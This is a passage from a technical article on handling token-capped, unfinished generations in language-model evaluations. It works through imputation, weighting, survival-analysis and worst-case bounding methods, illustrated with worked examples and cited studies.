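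Matching also discards completed generations, because one unfinished generation removes its partner. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) asked a model 117 questions with and without reference material from a curated collection. With a cap of 1,536 tokens, 42 of the 234 completions (18%) used all their tokens on reasoning and produced no output. Those 42 were in 28 of the 117 pairs (24%).

O'Hare reran both members of all 28 pairs with a cap of 4,096 tokens instead of dropping them. He excluded the three pairs that still had one empty response. The final sample had 114 pairs, 25 with the higher cap and 89 with the lower one. The reference material raised the average grade by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 5, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.45.

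Rerunning was better than dropping a quarter of the questions, and using the same cap for both members of a pair kept each comparison fair. However, the pooled average doesn't measure how much the reference material would help if every question had a cap of 1,536 tokens, or if every question had a cap of 4,096. O'Hare acknowledges this by calling the result a "mixed-budget estimand". The questions with the higher cap are exactly those on which the model had run long.

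The losses grow as an experiment adds conditions. In an earlier experiment on 57 of these questions, O'Hare compared four kinds of reference material with a cap of 1,536 tokens, and between 36% and 50% of the completions in each condition were empty. Only 20 questions had a grade in every condition, and none of the comparisons on those 20 was statistically significant. He repeated the experiment with five kinds of material, a cap of 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192. At most 5.4% of the completions in any condition were then empty, and 51 questions had a grade in every condition.

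Dropping incomplete groups can give a higher score than the full set could have achieved. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B 8,640 tasks in groups of six, and one of their measures credits a group only if all six decisions are right. After reruns at higher caps, 185 responses were still truncated, which left 144 of the 1,440 groups incomplete. Among complete groups, the model got 502 of 1,296 fully right, or 38.73%. But in 120 of the incomplete groups, it had already made a wrong decision on another task, so those groups had failed regardless of the missing responses. Even if the other 24, which could still have been fully right, had all succeeded, the score would have been 526 out of 1,440, or 36.53%.

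The 38.73% average is accurate for the complete groups, but it cannot be the average for the whole set because it leaves out 120 known failures. Li and colleagues also found that 149 of the 185 truncated responses came from the largest of three problem sizes, and they caution against treating the complete responses as an unbiased substitute for the full collection.

### What to publish with a completed-case mean

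Evaluators who report a completed-case mean should also report at least the cap, each model's cap rate and the number of generations they planned. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends reporting the stopping reasons and the distribution of response lengths as well. If cap rates differ between types of prompt, as Gemini's did between programming languages, a breakdown by type shows readers how dropping the unfinished generations changed the mix of prompts.

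Readers also need to know whether a truncated generation could earn credit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* ran Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic with a cap of 256 tokens and reports 51.55% accuracy, with 59.2% of responses truncated. Only 40.8% of responses finished, so more than a tenth of all responses must have been truncated but counted as correct, presumably because they had already stated the answer. Trying to recover the average for completed responses by dividing 51.55% by the completed share would give an impossible 126%.

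Lee and Kang set a good example by listing the planned, truncated and completed totals for every model. For Model A, the equivalent is "120 correct out of 150 completed; 200 planned; 50 stopped at 4,096 tokens". Readers can calculate both the completed-only average of 80% and the worst-case score of 60% from that line. They couldn't tell from "80%, n = 150" alone that there were another 50 runs.

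## Filling in the missing scores with a statistical model

A capped generation has no grade, but the evaluator still knows the prompt, the model and how other attempts at similar prompts turned out. Suppose Model A finishes half of its proofs and gets 60% of those right. For a proof it did not finish, 60% is a more sensible guess than zero or the 80% it averages over everything it finishes. Statisticians call filling in missing scores this way imputation. It gives a single estimate of θ, the average eventual score, which is easier to use than an interval when ranking models or following progress over time. However, it relies on an assumption about the capped runs that the evaluator can't confirm from the same records.

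### From a fixed value to a prediction

The simplest method gives every capped run the same score, c. The estimate is then

(1 − π)μ1 + πc,

which for Model A is 0.6 + 0.25c. Setting c to 0 gives the familiar 60%. On a test with four options per question, an evaluator might set c to 0.25, as if the model had guessed.

Mean imputation sets c to the completed-case mean, μ1. The estimate becomes (1 − π)μ1 + πμ1 = μ1, so Model A is back at 80%, the same result as dropping the capped runs. Mean imputation is worse than dropping them in one respect, because it makes the result look more precise. With 150 graded runs, the standard error of Model A's average is √(0.16/150), or 3.3 points. After mean imputation there are 200 scores, 50 of them exactly 0.8. Those 50 raise the count without adding any deviation from the mean, so the software reports a standard error of √(0.12/200), or 2.4 points. In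 general, the reported error is the completed-case error multiplied by 1 − π. Model A's 95% interval shrinks from ±6.4 points to ±4.8 without any new data.

Regression imputation uses the recorded features, X. The evaluator fits a model m(X) that predicts the score from those features, using the completed runs, and then averages its predictions over all n planned runs:

(1/n) Σ m(Xᵢ).

In the earlier example of sums and proofs, Model A got 90 of 100 completed sums and 30 of 50 completed proofs right, and the cap stopped another 50 proofs. The predictions are 90% for a sum and 60% for a proof, which gives the 75% calculated in that example.

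That 60% comes from only 50 proofs, and a single round of filling in treats it as if it were known exactly. Multiple imputation corrects for this. The evaluator draws a plausible success rate for proofs, given that 30 of 50 were right, then uses that rate to draw "right" or "wrong" at random for each capped proof, and averages all 200 scores. After M rounds of this, the final estimate is the mean of the M averages. Its variance follows a formula known as Rubin's rules, after the statistician Donald Rubin:

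V = W + (1 + 1/M)B.

W is the ordinary squared standard error, averaged over the rounds, and B is the variance of the M averages. Suppose five rounds fill in 24, 28, 30, 32 and 36 correct proofs. The averages are 72%, 74%, 75%, 76% and 78%, with a mean of 75%. W is about 0.00094 and B is 0.0005, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. Treating the filled-in scores from a single round as real data would have given 3.1 points.

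The wider interval accounts for the small number of completed proofs, but not for the possibility that the capped proofs were going worse than the completed ones. If only 10 of the 50 capped proofs would have been correct, θ is 65%, which is outside the 95% interval from multiple imputation (roughly 67% to 83%).

### Weighting, and a method with two chances to be right

An evaluator can also leave the missing scores blank and give more weight to the completed runs that resemble them. Let e(X) be the estimated probability that a run with features X finishes. Inverse probability weighting divides each completed score by that probability:

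(1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ / e(Xᵢ).

Model A always finishes sums and finishes half of its proofs, so each completed proof counts twice. The estimate is (90 + 30/0.5)/200, which is again 75%.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts from the outcome model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors that the model makes on completed runs:

(1/n) Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) / e(Xᵢ) ].

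If the evaluator overlooks the difference between sums and proofs and predicts 80% for both, the completed sums have 10 more correct answers than predicted and the completed proofs have 10 fewer. With the right weights, the shortfall on proofs counts double, so the correction is (10 − 20)/200, or −5 points, and the estimate is still 75%. The table gives all four combinations. The wrong finishing model puts the chance of finishing at 75% for both types.

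| Outcome model | Finishing model | Predictions only | Weights only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong | Right | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 75% | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The reason is that the bias is a product of two errors. Writing m* and e* for the true functions, it is the average of

(e* − e)(m* − m) / e,

which is zero if either model is right. When both are wrong in the example, it comes to five points.

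Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, apply this estimator to a different problem, ratings that human users never gave. They assume that scores are missing at random, as defined earlier, and that every score has some chance of being observed. They also allow for clusters, such as several questions from one user. Repeated attempts at one prompt also form a cluster. If ten attempts at a problem tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than one attempt at each of ten problems.

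Their simulations test both features. With 10,000 observations in clusters of up to 100, the 95% intervals contained the true average about 95% of the time only when the standard errors allowed for the clusters. In another simulation, where the true average was 5, the researchers deliberately made a model wrong by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. With clusters of 100, the doubly robust estimator had a mean squared error of about 0.06 as long as either model was right. When both were wrong, its error was 2.58, compared with 2.06 for the wrong outcome model alone. With only 1,000 observations, the errors were 5.40 and 1.96. Double robustness therefore does not protect an evaluator who has two poor models, and dividing by a badly estimated probability can add further error.

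Zeng and colleagues also used OpenAssistant Conversations, which contains 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations, with human ratings for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the ratings, with a probability that depended on a numerical summary of each message's text, and compared estimates from the remaining ratings with the true averages. Simple averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates came closer, but for humour the interval contained the true value only when it allowed for clusters instead of treating messages as independent.

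This is encouraging, but the researchers hid the ratings according to features that they then gave to the estimator, so the ratings were missing at random by construction. The exercise shows that the method works when that assumption holds. With a token cap, it isn't guaranteed to hold, because whether a run is cut off depends on how the reasoning is going, which may be hard to predict from a summary of the prompt.

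### Prompts that never finish

The requirement that every case has some chance of being observed is easy to overlook, and token caps often break it. Suppose that 20 of Model A's 100 proofs need a technique that always takes it past the cap. The other 80 proofs include all 50 that finished, 30 of them correctly. Three reasonable-looking calculations now disagree:

- Weighting, with the total divided by all 200 runs, gives 69%. The 20 proofs have no completed run to stand in for them, so they count as zero.
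- Weighting, with the total divided by the sum of the weights (180), gives about 77%, because the 20 proofs drop out.
- An outcome model that treats all proofs alike gives 75%, because it assumes that the 20 would have gone like the others.

Nothing in the data favours one of these over the others. If one of the 20 runs finishes, the estimate is only slightly better, because that run then represents all 20, and whether it is right or wrong moves the estimate by ten points. Zeng and colleagues note that their estimator can be unstable when the probability of being observed is close to zero.

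One way round this is to borrow from other models that did finish the same questions. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fit an item response model, a tool from educational testing, to a table with a row for each language model and a column for each question. In its simplest scaling, the probability of a right answer is

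1 / (1 + exp(−(ds + b))),

where s is the language model's ability, b is how easy the question is, and d is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The fit uses only the filled cells, and the formula then supplies a probability for each empty one. If nine other models finished a proof that Model A never finishes, their results say something about how hard it is.

Qu and colleagues tested this on artificial tables with scores missing in several patterns. In the harshest pattern, they picked some questions at random and hid every wrong answer to them. They report that their method still ranked the models well, whereas a standard program repeatedly failed to produce estimates. But the averages can be wrong even when the ranking is good. Every remaining answer to those questions is correct, so the natural prediction for a hidden answer is also "correct", even though all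 the hidden answers were wrong. An evaluator who uses other models' scores to fill in capped runs will make the same mistake if most of those runs are wrong.

None of these methods can use run length as a feature, even though long runs are the ones in doubt. Every completed run is shorter than the cap, so there are no completed runs as long as the capped ones to learn from. Using length requires a different approach.

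### Treating length as a survival time

The length of a capped generation is right-censored, like the survival time of a patient still alive when a trial closes: all we know is that it exceeds the cap. Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, applies the usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It estimates the share of runs that end within L tokens as

F(L) = 1 − Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

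where the product runs over the lengths up to L at which some run ended, dᵢ is the number that ended at that length, and nᵢ is the number still going just before it.

Suppose one run ends at 100 tokens, another is cut off at 200, a third ends at 300 and a fourth is cut off at 400. All four runs reach 100 tokens and one ends there, so the factor is 3/4. Only two reach 300 and one ends there, so the factor is 1/2. Multiplying the factors gives 3/8, so the estimated share that ends within 300 tokens is 1 − 3/8, or 62.5%. Dropping the cut-off runs would give 100%, and treating the cut-off points as real endings would give 75%. The run cut off at 200 tokens helps the estimate because it is known to have lasted at least that long.

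Nagpal tested the method on recorded chatbot conversations where the full length of each final reply was known. A reply counted as cut off if it and the conversation before it did not fit in a 512-token window. The true share of replies that were at most 256 tokens long was 49.1%. The table gives the estimates for the two parts of the dataset.

| Method | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
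| Drop the cut-off replies | 60.1% | 65.3% |
| Treat the cut-off point as the real length | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 48.0% | 46.6% |

The estimator relies on the cut-off point being unrelated to how long the reply would have been. That may not be quite true here, because replies in long conversations were cut off early, and those conversations may call for different replies.

The gain also depends on the cut-off points varying. Most evaluations use one cap for every run, so no run is cut off before another ends. With n runs, the factors are then (n − 1)/n, (n − 2)/(n − 1) and so on, which cancel to give an estimated share of runs finished after k endings of k/n. Kaplan–Meier therefore gives the same result as counting the finished runs, and its curve stops at the cap. For Model A, the curve reaches 75% at 4,096 tokens. That is enough to find the median length but not the mean, which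 depends on how long the other 25% would have continued.

### Two ways to end

Kaplan–Meier deals only with length, while an evaluator also cares whether the answer is right. Studying correct endings alone by treating wrong answers as cut off overstates success. Suppose one of four runs ends wrong at 100 tokens, one ends right at 200 and two reach the cap. Treating the wrong answer as cut off, as if that run could still have ended correctly, gives a success rate of one third by 200 tokens instead of the actual one quarter.

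Statisticians handle this with competing risks, in which one event rules out the other. Jiang and colleagues built their method, CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), on this idea. As before, T is the length at which a run ends by itself. Let J be 1 if the answer is then right and 2 if it is wrong. Each kind of ending has a hazard, which is the rate at which runs still going at length t end in that way:

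hₖ(t | X) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + ε, J = k | T ≥ t, X) / ε, as ε shrinks to zero.

X holds the question's features and the model configuration. The hazards determine the probability of still running at t, and of having ended in each way by t:

S(t | X) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u | X) + h₂(u | X)] du)

Fₖ(t | X) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u | X) hₖ(u | X) du

Accuracy among completed runs is F₁/(F₁ + F₂), which equals F₁/(1 − S) because F₁ + F₂ + S = 1 at every length. This is μ1 as a function of the cap.

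The fitting procedure looks for hazards that make the recorded runs as likely as possible. The three attempts at the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, described earlier, show what each record contributes:

| Run | Contribution to the likelihood |
|---|---|
| Answers 97 (right) after 1,478 tokens | h₁(1478) · S(1478) |
| Answers 353 (wrong) after 3,032 tokens | h₂(3032) · S(3032) |
| Still testing 43 at 4,096 tokens | S(4096) |

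Jiang and colleagues trace the wrong answer to one error, a remainder of 13 instead of 33. The capped run contributes only the fact that it had not ended, so its term would be the same whether it was about to find 97 or make the same error.

In CRATER, the logarithm of each hazard is the sum of three parts: ten features that summarise the question's text, a time trend shared by all models, and a flexible adjustment for each configuration and kind of ending. Jiang and colleagues fitted it to 1,400 competition problems and tested it on 1,387 others. Each of ten configurations attempted every problem ten times, and 9,523 of the 278,700 runs (3.42%) reached the cap. On the test problems, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.091, a modest improvement on the 0.100 for a version that used no information about the question and kept the hazards constant over time.

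The paper mainly uses CRATER for routing, which means choosing a model and a token cap for each question before generating anything. For each of 80 combinations of model and cap, CRATER predicts the chance of a correct answer within the cap and the expected number of tokens. The router then weighs that chance against the cost of the tokens. Always using the strongest model, Gemma4-31B, with the full cap gave 97.30% correct. CRATER's router gave 96.42% at a mean cost 53.39% lower. A simpler router, which looked up the most similar training questions, reached almost the same accuracy as CRATER's and lowered the mean cost by 43.95%.

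These savings are based on hypothetical prices that rise with the number of parameters a model uses, which makes Gemma4-31B by far the most expensive option. When Jiang and colleagues gave all the models the same base price, the saving fell to between 5.55% and 11.73%, and accuracy fell by more than their one-point limit. The router also kept the full cap in most of its choices, so the saving comes largely from picking cheaper models.

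A second application shows how much the question's features leave out. Jiang and colleagues used CRATER to predict the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds within 512 tokens. Using its probabilities without adjustment gave 90.1%, but the true figure was about 51.4%. Allowing questions with the same predicted chance to differ in difficulty brought the prediction to 52.1%. These hidden differences also matter for imputation, because scores are not missing at random if the questions that reach the cap are harder than their features suggest.

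### Past the cap

CRATER doesn't estimate θ, because its predictions stop at the cap. With one common cap, the records fix the shares that end correctly, end wrongly and remain unfinished at every budget up to the cap. In this notation, the identity for θ becomes

θ = F₁(c) + S(c) · μ0,

where μ0 is as unknown as before.

An evaluator who wants θ anyway has to assume how the hazards continue. One simple assumption is that their ratio stays where it was at the cap, which gives

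μ0 = h₁(c) / (h₁(c) + h₂(c)).

If Model A's runs were ending correctly twice as often as wrongly just before the cap, μ0 would be two thirds and θ about 77%. But that ratio may well keep changing after the cap, since it changes so much before it. In the fitted curves, the rate of correct endings rises early and then falls for every configuration. For five of the ten, including Gemma4-31B, wrong endings become more frequent than correct ones before the cap.

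The formula also assumes that every run ends. If a fraction q never does, the share still running levels off at q instead of falling to zero, and the mean length is infinite. The Gemini runs that Lee and Kang found repeating a single character may be examples. For Model A, any q from 0 to 25% fits the records equally well. If 20 of its 50 capped runs would never end and the evaluator scores those as zero, the estimate drops from 77% to 70%. An evaluator who has no basis for choosing q or the ratio can report an interval instead.

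Reruns with a higher cap give some idea of how far such extrapolations can miss. In the programming study by Gao and colleagues, 150 of Qwen3.8-27B's 500 runs were unfinished at 128,000 tokens, and 124 were still unfinished at 250,000. A model that gave every unfinished run the same chance of ending at each token would have predicted about 48. A more flexible curve might have come closer, but the data up to 128,000 tokens would not have shown which curve to use.

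Imputed scores can be just as inaccurate. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compares the same outputs at several very short token caps and reports that no output's correctness changed between 40 and 256 tokens for any of five models. On one test, Gemma 4 26B-A4B hit the 40-token cap on 248 of 348 outputs, and 84 outputs were correct. If those 84 were all among the 100 that had finished, the completed-case mean was 84%, and mean imputation would have credited the model with about 208 more correct answers. By 256 tokens, 188 of the 248 had finished, and the number correct was still 84.

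## Reporting the lowest and highest possible averages

Estimates of Model A's average so far range from 60% to 80%, depending on what the evaluator assumed about its 50 capped runs. Of the 200 runs, 120 ended correctly and 30 ended wrongly, so the average must lie between 60%, if every capped run is scored as wrong, and 85%, if every one is scored as correct. An evaluator who would rather not defend an assumption can report these two limits, known as worst-case bounds.

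The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in 1989 for the selection problem, in which researchers see an outcome for only some people, such as wages for those who work. He extended it to treatment effects in 1990. In 2000, he and Joel Horowitz applied it to randomised trials in which some patients' outcomes or recorded characteristics were missing, and in 2003 he set out the general theory in a book. The field is now called partial identification because the data and stated assumptions narrow a quantity to a set of possible values but don't determine which one is correct.

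Manski accepts assumptions but objects to analysts building them in from the start, because readers then can't tell how much of a result comes from the data. He wants analysts to report what follows from the data alone, then add assumptions openly and show how far each one narrows the answer. For Model A, that means publishing "60% to 85%" before "75%, if the capped proofs would have gone like the completed ones".

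Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, gives two reasons for this. Conclusions can win wide agreement if they need only weak assumptions, but strong assumptions often provoke disputes. Scientists who want people to trust what they claim to know should also be honest about what they don't know. He blames the "lure of incredible certitude" for poorly supported exact estimates, since the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public wants simple recommendations. Many researchers still prefer a single number, partly because bounds can be too wide to settle anything.

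### Deriving the bounds

The bounds follow from the identity for the average eventual score,

θ = (1 − π)μ1 + πμ0.

Every score lies between 0 and 1, so μ0, the average eventual score of the capped runs, does too. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives

(1 − π)μ1 ≤ θ ≤ (1 − π)μ1 + π.

For Model A, the limits are 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% and 60% + 25% = 85%. Model B got 133 of its 200 runs right and hit the cap on 10, so its limits are 66.5% and 71.5%.

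These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or an assumption. To prove this, take any value v between the two limits and let

m = (v − (1 − π)μ1) / π,

which lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose that a share m of the capped runs would have ended correctly and the rest wrongly. Then θ is exactly v. The evaluator's records would look the same for every choice of v, because a capped run leaves no score, so the records can't rule any of these values out.

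The width of the interval equals the cap rate, π, regardless of how well the model did on the runs it finished. If scores run from a to b instead of from 0 to 1, the width is π(b − a), so a cap rate of 25% on a scale from 0 to 5 gives an interval 1.25 points wide. For a quantity with no maximum, such as the number of tokens a run would eventually use, the average has no upper bound.

Counting capped runs as failures gives the lower limit. The completed-case mean also lies inside the interval, at a fraction of the way up equal to the mean itself. Model A's mean of 80%, for example, is four-fifths of the way from 60% to 85%. Dropping capped runs therefore gives an estimate close to the upper limit if a model does well on the runs it finishes, and close to the lower limit if it does badly.

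### Runs that would never end

The derivation relies on every capped run having an eventual score, but a run that never ends has none. The interval still holds under either of two ways of handling such runs.

The evaluator can give endless runs a score of zero. The bounds already include zero as a possible score, so θ stays between 60% and 85%. If the evaluator can show that 20 of Model A's 50 capped runs would never have ended, at most 30 can add to the 120 correct answers, and the upper limit falls to 75%.

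The evaluator can instead define θ as the average over runs that would eventually end. If 20 runs are endless, between 120 and 150 of the remaining 180 are correct, so the average is between 66.7% and 83.3%. If all 50 are endless, the average is exactly 80%. The average stays between 60% and 85% for any number of endless runs, so an evaluator who doesn't know that number can report the original interval under either definition, but should still say which one applies.

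### Comparing two models

The difference between Model A and Model B is lowest when A has its lowest possible score and B its highest (60 − 71.5 = −11.5 points), and highest in the opposite case (85 − 66.5 = +18.5 points). This range is 30 points wide, the sum of the two models' cap rates. It includes both earlier results, a 10-point lead for A when the evaluator drops capped runs and a 6.5-point deficit when they count as failures, so the data do not determine which model is better.

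The range is sharp because the missing scores belong to separate runs. All 50 of A's capped runs could have failed while all 10 of B's succeeded, or the other way round. When the two averages depend on the same unknowns, subtraction can give a range that is too wide. Qi and Xiong (2026), in *The Missing Corner*, give an example in which one average lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other, always 0.2 higher, lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The only possible difference is 0.2, but subtracting the extremes gives a range from 0 to 0.4 because it pairs 0.5 with 0.5 and 0.3 with 0.7.

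In language model evaluations, this happens when two systems share a generation. For example, a router that passes some questions to Model A gets the same answers to them as Model A would on its own. If one of those answers is missing, it is missing for both systems and contributes zero to the difference.

Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs*, works through a real case. An AI agent answered questions about the source code of Python packages. Once the agent had read a certain amount, the software split the run into two continuations. One kept the full text of what the agent had read. The other replaced older material with short excerpts, though the agent could look up the originals. Each could make at most 12 further calls to the model. The software ran them one after the other and never started the second if the first used all 12 calls without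 answering.

Zhang counts a continuation that used up its calls as a failure, because the study asks whether the agent answers correctly within 12 calls. Only the ten continuations that never ran have unknown outcomes. Over 27 tasks, the full-text version had 14 successes, 6 failures and 7 unknowns, and the excerpt version had 12 successes, 12 failures and 3 unknowns. The excerpt version's result therefore lies between nine fewer successes than the full-text version and one more. On the 15 tasks where both versions gave an answer, each got 12 correct.

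Zhang also tested a rule that used excerpts only when the agent's history was at least 93,641 bytes long. The rule had 14 successes, 9 failures and 4 unknowns, so its total lies between 14 and 18, while the total for always using the full text lies between 14 and 21. Subtracting the extremes gives −7 to +4. But the rule chose the full text in 19 of the 27 tasks, and in those tasks the two policies have the same outcome, even if nobody observed it. Only the other eight can make a difference:

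| Tasks | Outcome with full text | Outcome with excerpts | Rule minus full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 where the rule chose full text | Same run for both policies | Not used | 0 |
| 1 | Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| 1 | Correct | Failed | −1 |
| 3 | Correct | Correct | 0 |
| 3 | Never ran | Failed | −1 to 0 |
| All 27 | | | −3 to 0 |

The sharp range is therefore −3 to 0, so the rule cannot have beaten the full text on these tasks. The wider range came from counting the four unknown outcomes that the policies share as successes for one policy and failures for the other.

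Worst-case bounds account for missing scores but not for wrong ones. Zhang had used four of the 27 tasks to choose the rule's threshold. Over the other 23, the sharp range is −4 to −1, so the rule would certainly have done worse. But one of those tasks requires a file path whose correct form depends on the operating system, and the surviving prompt doesn't specify which system to assume. Without that task, the range is −3 to 0, and a tie is possible again.

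### Scores built from several generations

Some evaluations give a single score to a group of generations. A model might earn credit for a task only if every attempt succeeds, or if at least one does. One observed outcome can determine such a score even when others are missing.

Zhang (2026), in *Correct Now, Insufficient Later*, uses an all-must-pass score to test how well AI systems compress their memories. The system stores a log of events in at most 1,200 bytes. The test pairs two logs that give the same answer to the current question but can give different answers after a later event. For example, if the value is X in both logs but was previously A in one and B in the other, an event that cancels X makes A the right answer for one log and B for the other. A second kind of event gives both logs the same new value. Two logs and two kinds of event make four questions, and the system earns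 credit only if it gets all four right.

If any of the four answers is wrong, the group scores 0 whatever the missing answers would have been. If none is wrong but at least one is missing, the score could be 0 or 1. Zhang applied this to 48 groups, made from 24 pairs of logs with two repeats. Incomplete answers scored zero, so the missing outcomes come from infrastructure failures. With a DeepSeek model, a fixed rule for choosing what to keep passed 45 groups. Memories written by the model passed 19, with one more unresolved. The fixed rule's lead is therefore 25 or 26 groups (52.1 or 54.2 percentage points). With a GLM model, the lead is 29.2 to 31.3 points.

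Li and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B groups of six decisions. Truncation left 10% of the groups incomplete, but most of those had already failed, so the model's score lies between 34.9% and 36.5%. This range is 1.7 points wide, and it would have been 10 points wide without counting those failures.

Grouping can also widen the interval, because a larger group has more chances to contain a capped run. Suppose Model A makes four independent attempts at each question, each with a 60% chance of ending correctly, 15% of ending wrongly and 25% of hitting the cap. The chance that all four are correct lies between 0.6⁴ and 0.85⁴, or 13% and 52%, an interval of 39 points compared with 25 for a single attempt. The chance that at least one is correct lies between 1 − 0.4⁴ and 1 − 0.15⁴, or 97.4% and 99.9%.

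The usual measure of whether at least one attempt succeeds is pass@k, the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a correct one. If c of a question's n attempts are correct, the standard formula is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Pass@k never falls as c rises. To get the bounds, we therefore calculate it once with the known correct attempts and once with the capped attempts added to them. If a question has ten attempts, of which three are correct, five are wrong and two hit the cap, c lies between 3 and 5:

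| k | Lowest pass@k | Highest pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

When k equals n, a question with at least one success scores 1. A question with no observed success and at least one capped attempt could score either 0 or 1. Such questions are often hard, and there can be many of them. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) had two Qwen3.5 models attempt each of 30 English competition problems 64 times. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, 84% to 90% of the generations hit the cap, and each model solved 12 problems at least once. With a cap of 65,536 tokens, each solved 29.

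### When the grader runs out of tokens

A language model used as a grader also has a token cap, so a finished answer can lack a grade because the grader ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. The worst-case method handles this the same way, setting the missing grade first to the lowest possible score and then to the highest.

Taşaltı and colleagues studied this in an audit of CoT-Pass@k, a version of pass@k that counts a correct answer only if a language model also approves the reasoning behind it. The grader judges each correct solution three times, usually with a cap of 16,384 tokens per judgment. The solution passes if more judgments approve it than reject it, and a judgment that stops without a verdict counts as neither. The table shows which votes could still go either way when a judgment stops without a verdict.

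| Three judgments | Rule used in the audit | Stopped ones count as approvals | Stopped ones count as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 approve, 1 stops | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 approves, 2 stop | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1 approves, 1 rejects, 1 stops | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 1 rejects, 2 stop | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| All 3 stop | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 2 reject, 1 stops | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Two matching verdicts therefore settle the vote. At k = n, one correct solution with two approvals also settles the question's score, so stopped judgments can affect the score only on questions without such a solution.

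The audit measures the grader's effect by subtracting CoT-Pass@64 from Pass@64. With recent solvers in thinking mode, this gap averaged 5.7 points when Gemma4 was the grader and 1.4 points when Qwen3.6 graded the same solutions. Gemma4 hit its token cap on 33% to 54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5 solutions, depending on the benchmark and solver. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted these stopped judgments as approvals, 92.7% of the gap disappeared, leaving about 0.4 points. The token cap could therefore account for nearly all of the gap.

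That calculation gives only one end of the range. Counting stopped judgments as rejections would give the other end, but the audit does not report that figure for this gap. The gap could then be larger than the published 5.7 points, because a solution can currently pass with one approval and two stopped judgments.

With the older Qwen2.5 solvers, the gap was between 19.7 and 21.5 points, depending on which of four graders judged the solutions. Counting every stopped judgment as an approval still left a gap of at least 12.5 points under Gemma4 and more under the other three, so most of the gap comes from rejections. Those rejections could still be wrong, because the bounds account only for missing verdicts, not mistaken ones. When the researchers changed a number in the middle of otherwise correct solutions, the three graders they tested accepted 92% to 98% of them, about as many as before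 the change.

### Missing outcomes and sampling error

The intervals so far describe only the runs in the evaluator's file. To estimate how the model would do on other questions of the same kind, the evaluator also has to allow for sampling error, since another 200 runs would give slightly different limits.

Model A's lower limit is the share of runs that ended correctly, 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or 3.5 points. Its upper limit is the share that ended correctly or hit the cap, 85%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. An obvious 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the lower limit to 1.96 above the upper limit, or 53.2% to 89.9%. In repeated samples, such an interval would contain both true limits at least 95% of the time, apart from small approximation errors.

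In 2004, Guido Imbens and Manski pointed out that this is more than most people need. They usually want an interval that covers the true average θ, which can't be at both ends at once. If θ is at the lower limit and the upper limit is 25 points away, the interval can realistically miss θ only by starting too high. The whole 5% chance of error can then go to that end, which reduces the multiplier from 1.96 to 1.645. Model A's interval becomes 54.3% to 89.2%.

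A fixed multiplier of 1.645 would be too small when few runs are capped. With no capped runs, the two limits coincide, an ordinary confidence interval can miss on either side, and 1.645 would give only 90% coverage. Imbens and Manski therefore choose the multiplier C that satisfies

Φ(C + w/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where w is the width of the worst-case interval, s is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When w is 0, C is 1.96, and as w/s grows, C falls towards 1.645. For Model B, whose interval is only five points wide, C is already down to about 1.65, and the 95% interval is 61.0% to 76.8%.

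A larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about capped runs. If Model A's rates stay the same, the intervals are:

| Runs | Worst-case bounds | 95% Imbens–Manski interval | Points added by sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% to 85% | 54.3% to 89.2% | 9.9 |
| 2,000 | 60% to 85% | 58.2% to 86.3% | 3.1 |
| 20,000 | 60% to 85% | 59.4% to 85.4% | 1.0 |

These standard errors treat all runs as independent. If the evaluator made several attempts at each prompt, resampling by prompt is safer. The evaluator draws a random sample of prompts with replacement, keeps all attempts at each prompt together, and recalculates both limits. Both limits have to come from the same sample because they share the completed runs. After a few thousand samples, the interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower limits to the 97.5th percentile of the upper limits.

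In the memory experiment, Zhang did this by resampling pairs of logs 2,000 times. The range for the fixed rule's lead widened from 52.1–54.2 points to 39.6–64.6 points for DeepSeek, and from 29.2–31.3 to 10.4–47.9 for GLM. Missing outcomes account for only about two points of each interval's width, so more logs would narrow the intervals far more than recovering the lost answers would. Zhang calls the intervals approximate because each of the six types of task had only four pairs of logs.

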